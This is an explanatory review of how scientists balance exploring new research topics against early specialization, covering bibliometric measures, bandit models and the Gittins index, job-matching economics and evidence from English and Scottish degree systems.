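# Exploration versus early specialization in scientific careers

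## What counts as exploring or specializing in science, and how is it measured?

In science, exploration means working on unfamiliar topics, partly to learn which ones are promising or suit the researcher. Exploitation means continuing with a familiar topic to use what one has learned about it. Specialization is the share of a person's work that falls within one or a few topics. In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) connect the balance between exploration and exploitation to the "essential tension" between tradition and innovation that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described in the 1970s. Researchers now study this balance using publication records, sometimes covering tens of millions of papers.

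The tension between exploring and specializing is strongest for newcomers. It takes years of reading and training to reach the frontier of a topic, where a person can add something new. How well the topic fits the person's abilities and interests (the match quality) usually becomes clear only after some of those years have passed. Settling at once risks spending them on the wrong topic, while trying several topics delays reaching any frontier. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a literature review, lists how much researchers give up to enter or switch topics among the gaps in the literature.

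AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Newcomers to this young field face the choice between exploring and specializing early. The field is divided into research agendas, each with its own problem, methods and theory of how it would make AI safer. For example, one agenda might try to understand the computations inside a neural network, while another might try to supervise systems whose answers people cannot easily check.

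### The burden of knowledge

The standard reason for specializing comes from the economist Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). Jones observes that knowledge accumulates as technology advances, so each generation of innovators may have more to learn before it can contribute. People can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower area. Both responses reduce what one person can do alone, so people work in teams to combine their specialized knowledge.

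There is also a social reason. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, 2022) points to the "invisible college", the scattered group of people who work on the same problem and know one another's work. A researcher who stays in one area joins such a group and becomes known in it.

Neither argument settles when a newcomer should specialize. Jones explains why researchers end up specialized, but his explanation is consistent with specializing at 22 or at 30. It is also a reason to choose carefully, because someone who specializes in a topic that fits them badly has to repeat much of their training if they leave it.

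### Distinctions that change the answer

"Specialize early" can mean several things. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, separates specialization, the share of a person's work that is on one topic, from experience, the amount of work they have done on it. For example, a postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplantation is more specialized than a professor with 25 papers on heart transplantation and 25 on other topics, because the topic makes up 100% of the postdoc's work and 50% of the professor's. But the professor has five times the experience. Experience can keep growing after specialization reaches its maximum of 100%, and a paper on another topic lowers specialization without changing experience.

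Alnor argues that experience, not specialization, gives scientists command of a literature and standing among the people who write it. In Alnor's biomedical data, experience also predicted highly cited papers better than specialization did. If Alnor is right, a newcomer who spends a year on a second topic delays their progress in the first but does not undo it.

How specialized a scientist appears also depends on the period measured. De Rassenfosse and colleagues divided careers into three-year windows and measured concentration within each window separately from change between windows. Someone who spends three years on one disease and the next three on another is a specialist in each window but fairly spread out over the six years. Someone who studies both diseases throughout would have the same list of topics but be less specialized within each window. Comparing only the start and end of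 a career can miss such differences. *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017) compares a scientist's first papers with the last ones and gives a score of 0 when the mix of topics is identical, so a person who spent twenty years on other topics and then returned to the original ones would score close to 0.

A simple count of topic switches treats a short move, such as from statistics to machine learning, the same as a long one, such as from acoustics to lasers. Yang and colleagues, who give these examples, therefore measure both how often scientists switch and how far they move. Exploration propensity is the share of a scientist's papers that touch at least one area absent from the previous five papers. Exploration distance is the average distance between each paper's topics and those of the previous five, based on a network of which topics occur together in papers. Earlier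 studies disagree about whether frequent switchers receive more citations or fewer. Yang and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement comes from relying on a single measure, and some from differences between researchers that nobody had accounted for.

Finally, a paper's breadth does not determine whether its author is a specialist or a generalist. A researcher who works at the intersection of two fields, but always on the same few topics, is a specialist by de Rassenfosse and colleagues' definition. A generalist, whose work spreads over many fields across a career, may write only narrow papers, each in a different field.

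The breadth of papers and the breadth of individual researchers have not changed together. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by about 37%, and the topics within a paper became slightly closer, by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated breadth of established researchers' own recent work rose by 0.019, but the 95% interval of −0.008 to 0.046 includes no change. Jones's argument implies that teams should grow and researchers should become more specialized. Only the growth in teams was clear, though twelve years is a short time to test a claim about generations.

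### Measuring focus: topic entropy

Entropy is a common way to express how evenly a person's papers spread over topics. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, use this form:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of the person's papers on topic i, and n is the number of papers. For someone with six papers, three on one topic, two on a second and one on a third, the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With natural logarithms, the sum is 0.347 + 0.366 + 0.299 = 1.011, and dividing by log 6 (1.792) gives a score of 0.56. The score would be 0 if all six papers were on one topic and 1 if each were on a different topic.

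Before his hot streak, a run of unusually high-impact papers, the chemist John Fenn, for example, worked on subjects ranging from excitation on hot surfaces to dimers, and scored 0.55. During the streak he concentrated on electrospray ionization, the technique for which he won a Nobel Prize in 2002, and scored 0.25.

The score depends heavily on how finely a classification divides science into topics. Kim and colleagues rated university faculty using 19 broad subject headings, according to the review *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025), while the medical vocabulary that Alnor uses has more than 30,000 terms. A cardiologist who moves from heart failure to transplantation would change topics in the medical vocabulary but probably stay under the same broad heading. Liu and colleagues link any two of a scientist's papers that share a reference and treat the resulting clusters as that scientist's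 topics, so they don't need a ready-made list.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) notes that field counts and entropy also rise with career length, simply because each extra paper is another chance to enter a new field. Dividing entropy by log n doesn't make long and short careers comparable, and it can overcorrect. Sixty papers split 30, 20 and 10 have the same shares as the six above, yet they score 0.25 instead of 0.56. One fix is to compare equal numbers of papers, as Liu and colleagues do for scientists by sliding a five-paper window along each career. *The Longevity of Innovation* instead fits a curve, F ~ N^β, where N is the number of papers a scientist has written so far and F is the number of fields they have reached. Scientists with a high β are the generalists. Writing four times as many papers doubles the number of fields when β is 0.5, but adds only about 40% when β is 0.25.

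The choice of measure affects recent claims that AI is helping scientists work across more fields. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports an apparently large rise in the entropy of scientists' fields, from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025. Nee and colleagues, using a different measure of breadth, also found a rise among established researchers between 2010–2014 and 2023–2025. The rise was 0.033 when they measured each person's last five years of work, but only 0.017, with an interval that included zero, when they measured the last ten works. Some of the apparent increase in breadth may therefore just reflect people publishing more.

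### Measuring distance: pivot size

Entropy describes a collection of papers, while pivot size measures how far one new paper departs from its author's earlier work. Hill and colleagues count how often each journal is cited in the new paper and in the author's earlier papers, then subtract the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts from 1. Pivot size runs from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no journal in common).

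Suppose an author's earlier papers cited journal A eight times, journal B twice and journal C never. Their new paper cites A once, B once and C eight times.

1. Multiply the matching counts and add them up: 8×1 + 2×1 + 0×8 = 10.
2. Find the length of each list, the square root of its summed squares: √(64 + 4 + 0) ≈ 8.25 for the old counts and √(1 + 1 + 64) ≈ 8.12 for the new ones.
3. Divide 10 by the product of the lengths, about 67, to get a cosine similarity of 0.15.
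4. Subtract from 1. The pivot size is 0.85.

Only the proportions of references count, so a new paper with four references to A and one to B would have a pivot size of 0. Hill and colleagues use "pivot penalty" to mean the fall in a paper's success as its pivot size grows.

Journals are a rough stand-in for topics. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) raised concerns about using journals rather than fields. The choice could matter because two papers that mostly cite *Nature* and *Science* will look similar whatever they are about. Reference lists also show what a paper draws on, which can differ from its topic.

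Alnor also measures specialization with a cosine, between a team's publication record and the topics of a single paper. Experience is the same calculation without dividing by the size of the record. In the simplest version, for a new paper on heart transplantation, the postdoc has a specialization of 1 and an experience of 5. If the professor's other 25 papers are all on one second topic, the professor has a specialization of 25/√(25² + 25²) ≈ 0.71 and an experience of 25.

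### Which outcomes researchers count

Most studies score careers by the number of papers or by citations. A hit paper is one of the most cited in its field and year, usually in the top 5%; Alnor allows ten years for citations to accumulate. Novelty measures assess how unusual a paper's combination of earlier ideas is, often by checking how rarely other papers have cited the same sources together. Disruption measures assess whether later papers cite a work without citing its sources. The usual index takes the number of later papers that cite only the work, subtracts the number that cite both the work and its sources, and divides by the number that cite either or both. If 30 papers cite only the work, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the sources, disruption is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. Some studies simply record whether the person graduated or was still publishing some years later.

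The same choice can look good on one of these measures and bad on another, mainly because exploration makes results more variable. Suppose a steady researcher has ten papers with 20 citations each, and an explorer has nine papers with 5 citations and one with 155. Both average 20, but the explorer is likely to have more hits. Many studies, including Yang and colleagues', instead average the logarithm of citations so that a few highly cited papers don't dominate the result. On that scale, the explorer's typical paper has about 7 citations and the steady researcher's has 20. All of these measures are valid, but someone who needs one great result should care about hits, while someone who needs a job in two years may care more about the typical paper.

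Novelty and citations can also diverge. Yang and colleagues cite a separate work, Yang (2025), that links topic switching to more novelty and disruption, with possible losses on the traditional measures. Citations partly reflect standing, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge, so specialists may receive some of theirs for being well known in a small community. Risky moves also don't always raise the chance of exceptional success. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, found that students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to reach exceptional publication or citation impact.

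### Comparing people with themselves

If focused researchers get more citations, the reason may be that focus helps, or that people in strong laboratories are both more focused and more cited. Fixed effects are a statistical method for separating these explanations. They compare each person or team only with itself, which removes any stable difference between people or teams.

In a hypothetical example, two researchers are each observed over four periods. One works in a famous laboratory and gets 40 citations per paper in each of three focused periods and 36 in one scattered period. The other gets 10 in one focused period and 6 in each of three scattered ones. Across both researchers, focused periods average 32.5 citations per paper and scattered ones 13.5, a gap of 19. Within each researcher's own record, the gap is 4. The other 15 come from the famous laboratory, because its researcher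 is cited more in both kinds of period and accounts for three of the four focused ones.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues apply this to individuals across their three-year windows. Alnor applies it to teams, comparing hit papers with other papers by exactly the same group of authors, and then with those also from the same year. A team with no hits, or only hits, offers no comparison, so Alnor's sample falls from 992,519 papers to 31,683 with team fixed effects, and to 9,588 when the papers must also come from the same year.

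Fixed effects do not control for factors that change during a career. If a researcher narrows down in the same year that a topic becomes fashionable, or that a well-known collaborator arrives, the estimated effect of focus will include the whole gain. Fixed effects also cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. The main analysis by de Rassenfosse and colleagues covers 29,197 biomedical researchers with at least 100 papers each, so it excludes people who specialized early in an unproductive topic and then left science.

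## How long should a person explore before committing?

A researcher who tries another topic produces less now but gains information they can use for the rest of their career. Statisticians study this tradeoff with models of a gambler choosing among slot machines, and economists with models of workers who learn whether a job suits them by doing it. Both kinds of model support exploring early, but they leave out features of research that can reverse the advice.

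### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, each with an unknown payout rate, and can play only one at a time. Each play brings a payoff and some evidence about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never discover a better one whose first few plays were unlucky. Weber's Cambridge lecture *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* quotes the statistician Peter Whittle, who saw in this problem "a conflict evident in all human action: information versus immediate payoff". Weber's examples include choosing which drug to give the next patient and dividing research time among open problems.

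In the standard version, a machine doesn't change while nobody plays it. The gambler also values a payoff less the later it comes. A payoff one year away counts for β times as much as the same payoff today, where β, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A payoff two years away counts for β², and so on. A payoff of 1 every year forever is then worth 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β), which is 10 when β is 0.9 and 2 when β is 0.5. So a researcher with β = 0.9 plans roughly as if ten years remained, and one with β = 0.5 plans as if two years remained. A researcher may have a low β because they are impatient or because they might have to stop, for example if funding runs out.

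### A worked example

Suppose a researcher's known topic yields 0.5 a year, in whatever unit she measures success. An untried topic would yield 1 a year if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't. She gives it a 0.3 chance of suiting her, and she would know for certain after working on it for a year. She loses nothing by switching topics, and she has T years of work left.

1. If she stays with the known topic, she collects 0.5T.
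2. If she tries the new one, she collects 0.3 on average in the first year.
3. In each of the other T − 1 years, she gets 1 with probability 0.3, because she has kept the new topic, and 0.5 with probability 0.7, because she has gone back. The average is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65.
4. Trying therefore brings 0.3 + 0.65(T − 1) = 0.65T − 0.35. This beats 0.5T if 0.15T exceeds 0.35, which means T above 2.3.

Trying a new topic can be worthwhile even if it is worse on average than the known one and fails seven times in ten, because the scientist can stay with it for the rest of her career if it succeeds and drop it after a year if it fails. Compared with staying on the known topic, trying the new one lowers her expected output by 0.2 in the first year and raises it by 0.15 in every later year. Over 30 years the expected gain is 4.15, more than eight years of output on the known topic, but over two years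 she would expect to lose 0.05. Each year of delay reduces the gain by 0.15, so if she is going to try the new topic, she should do it soon.

With many such untried topics available, she should keep trying a new one each year until one suits her or only two years remain. Her chance of having found a suitable topic is 66% after three trials and 83% after five.

A new topic is more attractive to try when its yield is uncertain. The four untried topics below all yield 0.3 a year on average, and the scientist can always return to the known topic, which yields 0.5.

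| What the untried topic pays each year | Average payoff in later years | Trying pays if T exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 for certain | 0.50 | never |
| 0.6 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| 3 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 1.8 |

Because she can walk away from a bad result, a wider spread of outcomes helps her more than it hurts her. This is why the option in the last row is the best of the four to try, even though it fails nine times in ten.

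A person who moves between topics loses time, skill and standing, which weakens the case for exploring. Suppose she loses 0.5, a full year of output on the known topic, with each move. She loses 0.5 entering the new topic and, with probability 0.7, another 0.5 going back, for an average of 0.85. Now 0.15T must exceed 0.35 + 0.85 = 1.2, so T must be above 8. If she has five years of funding, she should try the new topic if she loses nothing by moving, but not if she loses 0.5 each time.

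An eight-year horizon may be longer than many scientists can count on. About half of those who enter a discipline now leave within five years, compared with 35 years in the 1960s, according to research covered in Taylor's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*. If the same fraction of those remaining leaves every year, the average stay has fallen from about 50 years to just under eight, which is close to the break-even point in the example. But some people leave because their topic was a poor fit and went badly, and trying other topics might have kept them in the discipline longer.

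### The Gittins index

The best plan is easy to calculate when there are two topics and a year's work gives a clear answer, but the number of possible plans becomes enormous when there are ten topics and a person learns about each gradually. Weber retells Whittle's story of an eminent scholar who, when asked how he would react to news of a solution, replied that such a problem could not be solved. John Gittins and a colleague had found a solution by 1974, and *Bandit Processes and Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins, 1979) gave a unified account of the method and explained how to do the calculations.

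The solution is to give each option a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on β and on what the gambler knows about that option. The best plan is always to work on the option with the highest index and recalculate its index as evidence comes in, so the gambler doesn't have to compare whole plans.

To find the index of an untried topic, imagine a known topic that pays λ every year. The index is the value of λ at which the researcher would not mind which of the two she starts with. For a topic that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, with the answer after one year, the steps are:

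1. Staying with the known topic forever is worth λ/(1 − β).
2. If she tries the new topic, it succeeds with probability p and is then worth 1/(1 − β). With probability 1 − p it pays nothing, and she takes the known topic from the second year on, which is worth βλ/(1 − β).
3. Setting the two choices equal and multiplying by 1 − β gives λ = p + (1 − p)βλ.
4. Solving for λ gives an index of p/(1 − (1 − p)β).

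With p = 0.3, the new topic's index is 0.81 when β is 0.9 and 0.46 when β is 0.5. The known topic in the worked example yields 0.5, so the patient researcher should try the new topic and the impatient one should not. The two choices are equally good at β = 0.57, which corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − 0.57) = 2.3 years, the same threshold as before.

The index is also the highest average payoff per year, with later years discounted, that a topic offers someone free to quit. At β = 0.9, a success is worth 10, so the expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 = 3. A success takes ten discounted years and a failure takes one, so the expected time is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. Dividing 3 by 3.7 gives 0.81 again. The average stays high because failures take up little of the expected time.

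When evidence builds up gradually, the index favors options with short records. In Weber's example with β = 0.9, one drug has two successes and three failures, and another has six successes and seven failures. The second has the better success rate, 46% against 40%, but the first has a slightly higher index and should go to the next patient. Five results leave much more uncertainty than thirteen, so the first drug could more easily be better than it looks. By the same reasoning, a student whose first two or three small projects on a topic went slightly worse than average has less reason to drop it than a student who has had a dozen such results.

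Weber proves that the rule is optimal by treating the index as a fee. Suppose a casino charges the gambler for each play of a machine, and sets the fee at the most he would pay to start playing, given that he can stop whenever he likes. This fee equals the machine's index. If bad luck makes the machine too expensive, the casino lowers the fee just enough to keep him interested, and it never raises the fee after good luck. On these terms, his expected winnings can't exceed the fees he expects to pay. Because fees never rise and early payments count for more than late ones, the discounted total of fees is largest if he always plays the machine with the highest current fee. A gambler who does this never leaves a machine during a lucky run, when it is worth more than its fee, so he breaks even on average. His expected winnings therefore equal the largest possible total of fees, and no other plan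 can bring him more.

### Learning whether a job fits

In 1979, the year of Gittins's paper, the economist Boyan Jovanovic applied similar reasoning to employment. In Jovanovic's model, neither the worker nor the employer knows at first how well the worker fits the job. They learn from the worker's output, so poor matches tend to end early and good ones last. The quality of a match depends on the particular combination of worker and job, so a worker who does badly in one job may do well in the next.

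Jovanovic's model also explains how experienced people can outperform beginners even if no one has improved. Suppose 100 people start on the untried topic in the worked example. They average 0.3 in the first year. The 70 people it doesn't suit then leave, and the remaining 30 average 1. Someone comparing veterans with beginners might attribute the difference to practice, when it arose only because the people the topic didn't suit had left.

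Robert Miller extended the approach from jobs to occupations in 1984, using the Gittins index. In Miller's model, as James's *Learning and Occupational Sorting* describes it, workers don't know how productive they would be in different occupations and spend their early years finding out. They should start with the risky occupations. At β = 0.9, the long shot that yields 3 with probability 0.1 has an index of 1.58, compared with 0.81 for the topic that yields 1 with probability 0.3, although both average 0.3. If the long shot fails, the safer choice is still available a year later.

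This advice assumes that a one-in-ten chance of 3 is as good as a steady 0.3. It may not be for someone who needs a job offer at the end of the year, or who is supporting a family on a stipend. The order also matters less if a person would need many years in the risky occupation to learn anything about their prospects there.

In Jovanovic's model, workers learn nothing about other jobs from the one they hold. Later models drop this assumption. In Papageorgiou's *Learning Your Comparative Advantages* (2014), workers discover on the job what they are relatively good at and move toward occupations that use it. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a computer programmer who finds that he enjoys teamwork and has good interpersonal skills, and so may do better in management. On this view, an unsuccessful year on one topic can still help a researcher choose the next.

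How much a student learns from a year of exploration depends on how abilities are related. If people differ mainly in general ability, failure on one topic suggests that a student will do worse on the others too. If they differ in comparative advantage, failure at theory might make a student more hopeful about experiments. Papageorgiou fitted the model to data and found that comparative advantage explained the data better than a single scale of ability. However, the data cover workers in general, and scientists may be more alike in the relevant skills because universities have already selected them.

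Gorry (2016), in *Experience and worker flows*, reasons that if past jobs help workers judge new ones, experienced workers should have fewer surprises when they move. Their wages in new jobs do vary less. For a researcher, the third change of topic should then be less risky than the first. James adds that a worker who turns out to be unusually able may leave for a more demanding occupation, so a move does not in itself show that the previous choice was a mistake.

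Jobs also differ in how quickly they reveal a worker's skills. *Experimentation and Job Choice*, by Antonovics and Golan, models firms and workers who can give up some output now in exchange for a job that reveals more. Experimenting is most valuable for the young, as in the simpler models, but the best amount starts very small, rises as workers gain experience and then declines. At the start, the lost output must therefore outweigh the value of the information. This qualifies the rule that exploration should come first. A student who can't yet carry out a project on any topic may learn little about fit from trying five topics, because a poor result could just mean that they lack basic skills.

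### What work histories show

In *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, Topel and Ward found that a typical young man in their US data works for seven employers in his first ten years of work, about two-thirds of his career total. This fits a period of exploration followed by commitment. But mobility would also fall with age if people built up skills and pensions they didn't want to lose, so the decline alone doesn't show that they were learning which jobs suited them.

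*The Complexity of Job Mobility among Young Men* (Neal, 1999) models workers who look for both a line of work and an employer. They can change employers within a career, but changing careers means leaving their employer. It is therefore best to settle on a career first, because someone who finds an excellent employer in the wrong career will have to give up both. If the model is right, workers should change careers early and rarely leave a career once they have begun moving between employers within it.

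Neal used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows young Americans over time, to study men changing jobs. He found that those who had already changed employers within their current career were much less likely to change careers. He reports in a 1998 working paper that this held even among men with similar amounts of experience in the career. Among men who had not yet made such a move, experience had little to do with whether they changed careers. If accumulated skill kept people in their careers, experience should have mattered in that group too. Another possible explanation for the result is that some men knew from the start what they wanted to do, so they changed employers within one career and never left it, without having searched for the right career.

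Two other patterns are hard to explain unless workers learn something about which jobs suit them. Papageorgiou notes that workers move in both directions between the same occupations, which they wouldn't do if everyone were simply moving to the better-paid one. In the published version of their paper (2012), Antonovics and Golan rate US occupations by how much they reveal about a worker's skills, and find that young Americans' job choices and wage growth were consistent with a trade-off between information and pay.

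Doctoral scientists seem to explore for longer. *Empirical Analysis of Career Transitions of Sciences and Engineering Doctorates* (Mishagina, 2007) used a US survey from 1973 to 2001 to follow about 15,000 white men with doctorates in natural science or engineering. About 72% began in research and development, and only half of those were still in it thirty years later. Of those who left research, 80% went to applied work such as teaching or technical consulting, and 20% left science and engineering. Moves were especially common during the first 16 years in a type of job.

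*Career Dynamics of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2008) tries to explain why most doctorates start in research, where they earn the least. It proposes that they begin without knowing their ability at one of the possible tasks, and that they and their employers learn it from their performance. On this account, low pay in research is like the cost of a trial. People accept it while they might still turn out to be good at the work, and many leave after finding out that they aren't.

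Some of the moves in Mishagina's data don't fit this explanation well. Scientists who moved from research to applied work were more likely to be tenured academics, who had presumably shown years earlier that they could do research. Moves of all kinds were less common when national spending on research was high, so people were responding to the supply of jobs as well as to what they had learned about themselves. Because the study tracks types of job, a chemist who switched from polymers to proteins within the same department would not count as having moved.

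Surveys of students separate a loss of interest from a lack of jobs more directly. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes how Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann followed 854 doctoral students in science and engineering. They asked students to rate careers while "putting job availability aside" (quoted in Inside Higher Ed). Within three years, nearly a third of those who had initially wanted a research faculty position no longer found it attractive. These students had chosen research and worked hard to be admitted, yet they misjudged how much they would like it. But students can't fully ignore the job market when they answer, and some may have talked themselves out of a career that looked unattainable.

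The trial can also be expensive for those who don't stay. Diethorn and Marschke (2023), in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, studied US biomedical scientists, about two-thirds of whom take postdoctoral positions. Most postdocs hope for a tenure-track research job, and postdoctoral training raises the chance of getting one by 21 percentage points. But ten years after the doctorate, only 23% of former postdocs have such a job, and 28% work in industry. Those in industry earn 16% less than colleagues who skipped the postdoc, and the gap can last until 15 years after the doctorate.

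Diethorn and Marschke trace most of the differences in pay between sectors to how well people's later work matches what they had practiced. Three-quarters of postdocs mainly do basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry do. Former postdocs who stay in academic research off the tenure track earn 16% more than colleagues who never did a postdoc. Diethorn and Marschke also find signs that people who take postdocs were more able to begin with, in which case the true pay penalty in industry is larger than estimated. In the worked example, a failed trial takes a year and leaves the old topic as valuable as before. The former postdocs in industry spent about five years on their trial and then earned less in the job they fell back on.

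### Where the models break down

The worked example assumes that a topic produces its full rate of output from the first day, but in research, output usually grows with experience. The Gittins index can allow for this, since the theorem lets a machine change when the gambler plays it, but the thresholds change a lot. Suppose both topics need two years of training that produce nothing, and the person learns in the third year whether the untried topic succeeds. Someone who commits to the known topic produces 0.5(T − 2). Someone who tries the new one produces T − 2 if it succeeds. If it fails, they have lost three years, need two more for training and produce 0.5(T − 5). Trying the new topic is then better only if T exceeds 9, instead of 2.3. The theorem fails if skills carry over from one topic to another, or if one topic provides evidence about others, as in Papageorgiou's model, because the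 value of a topic then depends on what else the person has done.

Research topics change while a scientist works on something else. Other people solve the good problems, methods improve, and a former specialist's knowledge goes out of date. Mathematicians call options that change this way restless bandits, the subject of the survey *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* (2010). The Gittins rule is not always best for them, because it assumes that an option stays the same until someone returns to it. If a year away permanently lowers the payoff of the known topic from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold in the worked example rises from 2.3 to 3.5 years. Change can also favor exploring, for instance when a new topic is about to become crowded and only early entrants will get the easy results.

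A fixed end date creates a similar difficulty. The theorem requires that each year be worth the same fraction of the year before it. This doesn't hold for a doctoral student with exactly four years of funding, because an untried topic loses value every year even if nobody learns anything about it.

An index rule scores each topic separately and picks the one with the highest score, which would be most useful to someone with many topics to choose from. In *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved that no such rule is always optimal when switching is costly, even if every switch costs the same.

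Their formulas also show that the best choice can depend on where a researcher starts. Suppose the untried topic has p = 0.3, β is 0.9 and each switch has a cost of 0.5. A researcher on the known topic should try the new one only if the known topic yields less than 0.59. A researcher who started on the uncertain topic should leave it immediately only if the known topic yields more than 0.86. If the known topic yields something between those values, both should stay where they are. Two people with the same abilities and beliefs would then be right to work on different topics because they started on different ones. This is a simple case of path dependence, in which an early choice itself changes later ones.

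An index fails here because the cost of switching back matters only to a researcher who might return to a topic. Whether they might return depends on the other topics, but an index is calculated from one topic alone. In Banks and Sundaram's counterexample, β is 0.5 and each switch costs 0.5. The researcher's current topic has a 3/17 chance of yielding 1 every year, another has a 27/50 chance, and each otherwise yields nothing. Any index that gives the right answer whenever one of the two topics has a known payoff must score the current topic at 0.300 and the other at 0.302, which implies moving at once. But moving at once is worth 0.580, while staying for a year and moving only after a failure is worth 0.592.

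In *A Generalized Gittins Index*, Glazebrook and Minty (2009) call finding the best plan with switching costs "famously intractable". One approach gives each option two numbers, one for a person already working on it and one for a person who would have to move to it. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* gives a faster way to compute both, but they only partly describe the best plan. Someone choosing between two or three topics can still compare the plans directly, as in the worked example.

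A year of research rarely settles whether a topic suits a person. If finding out takes L years instead of one, the threshold in the worked example is L times as long. At five years, the average time biomedical scientists spend as postdocs, the threshold rises from 2.3 to 11.7 years. It rises to 15.6 years if those who fail also earn 16% less afterward than before, as in Diethorn and Marschke's industry comparison.

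Misjudging whether a topic suits a researcher can do as much damage as finding out late. If she judges correctly after the first year 80% of the time and never revisits the decision, she will keep some topics that don't suit her and abandon some that do. The gain in each later year then falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and T must exceed 5, or 21 with the switching costs of the earlier example. These figures are upper limits because in practice she would notice some of the mistakes later, but a rejected first paper is probably less than 80% reliable as a sign of poor fit.

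Unlike a gambler choosing among slot machines, a researcher needs a supervisor, a grant or a job offer to try an option. In Papageorgiou's model, difficulty in finding positions delays learning and leaves people in occupations that don't suit them. Entering a field may also require a particular kind of experience. Diethorn and Marschke report that 90% of new tenure-track faculty in biomedicine had been postdocs, so a scientist who spends those years elsewhere may not be able to get a tenure-track job there later.

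A researcher who leaves a topic may also be unable to return to it. In the worked example, she returns to the known topic whenever the new one fails. If she could return only half the time, and otherwise had nothing, her average in later years would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475, less than the 0.5 she gets by staying. Trying the new topic would then be the worse choice, however many years she had left. A longer career favors trying it only if her chance of returning is above 57%, which is a good reason to keep up a collaboration on the old topic during the trial.

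## Do students who specialize later find better-matched fields?

Some countries make students choose a field before they enter university, while others let them try several before choosing. Students who wait know more about how well each field suits them, but they graduate with less training in the one they choose. Comparing the later careers of the two groups gives some idea of how much trying several fields helps students find one that suits them.

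### The trade-off and how to test it

*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud 2009) models a student who takes courses in several fields, then picks one and takes all remaining courses in it. Each course adds skill in its field and gives the student a rough indication of match quality, since a dull teacher or a bad term can hide a good match. The payoff from working in a field is αθ + βs, where θ is match quality, s is the number of courses taken in the field, and α and β are the returns to each.

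In Malamud's simulations, students take 21 courses and choose between two fields. Early choosers decide after two courses in each field, and late choosers after six. The noise in a single course has four times the variance of match quality itself. These assumptions imply the following:

| | Early choice | Late choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of picking the better-matched field | 70% | 78% |
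| Courses in the chosen field by graduation | 19 | 15 |
| Courses' worth of skill lost by moving to the other field | 17 | 9 |

Tripling the number of trial courses raises the chance of a correct choice by only eight percentage points, because each course reveals so little.

Graduates who chose the wrong field can still take a job outside it. Early choosers are more likely to have chosen wrong, but they also lose more field-specific skills by leaving. If a degree is valuable mainly for the skills it builds, late choosers should leave more often because they have fewer of those skills to lose. Early choosers should leave more often only if match quality matters enough to outweigh their greater loss of skills. A higher rate of leaving among early choosers is therefore evidence that trying several fields gives students useful information. But even if late choosers left more often, trying several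 fields might still have helped them somewhat.

### England and Scotland

English students apply to study a particular subject while they are still at school, and most English universities make anyone who changes subject start again. Scottish universities usually admit students to a broad faculty, have them take several subjects for two years and then let them choose. A Scottish degree typically takes four years instead of three, but many Scots enter university after one year less of school, so graduates of the two systems have spent about the same time in education. Scottish pupils also take their school-leaving exams in five or six subjects, compared with two or three in England. Any comparison of the two systems therefore includes differences in schooling as well as in the first years of university.

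Malamud used administrative records on people who finished a first degree in 1980, had a job within a year and were not continuing their studies. The sample included 10,455 graduates of English universities and 3,427 of Scottish ones. Malamud sorted both degrees and jobs into 12 categories and counted graduates as having switched if their job was in a different category from their degree, as when a physics graduate became a programmer.

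In England, 49% of graduates had switched, compared with 42% in Scotland. The gap was about 6 points among people with the same field of study and similar school grades and family backgrounds. It grew to about 9 points when Malamud used students' home region to predict where they would study. This adjustment matters because an undecided English student might pick a Scottish university to delay choosing a field, which would raise the switching rate among Scottish graduates for reasons other than the system itself.

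The gap also varied by field. Among people who graduated between 1980 and 1992, it was 14 points in mathematics and computing, 10 in biology and 5 in the physical sciences. Malamud found no significant gap in health, where only 4% of graduates switched and the training is highly specialized in both countries.

### Could something else explain the gap?

During university, when changing field was easier, 18% of Scottish students did so, compared with 7% of English students. This suggests that Scots didn't make fewer changes after graduation just because they were less inclined to change direction.

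Welsh students specialize as early as English ones, so if timing explains the gap, Wales and England should have similar switching rates. Among graduates in the same field, the estimated difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 points either way. Malamud also compared people with graduate degrees, which require early specialization in both England and Scotland, and again found no significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence because its interval runs from about 6 points less switching in Scotland to 10 points more.

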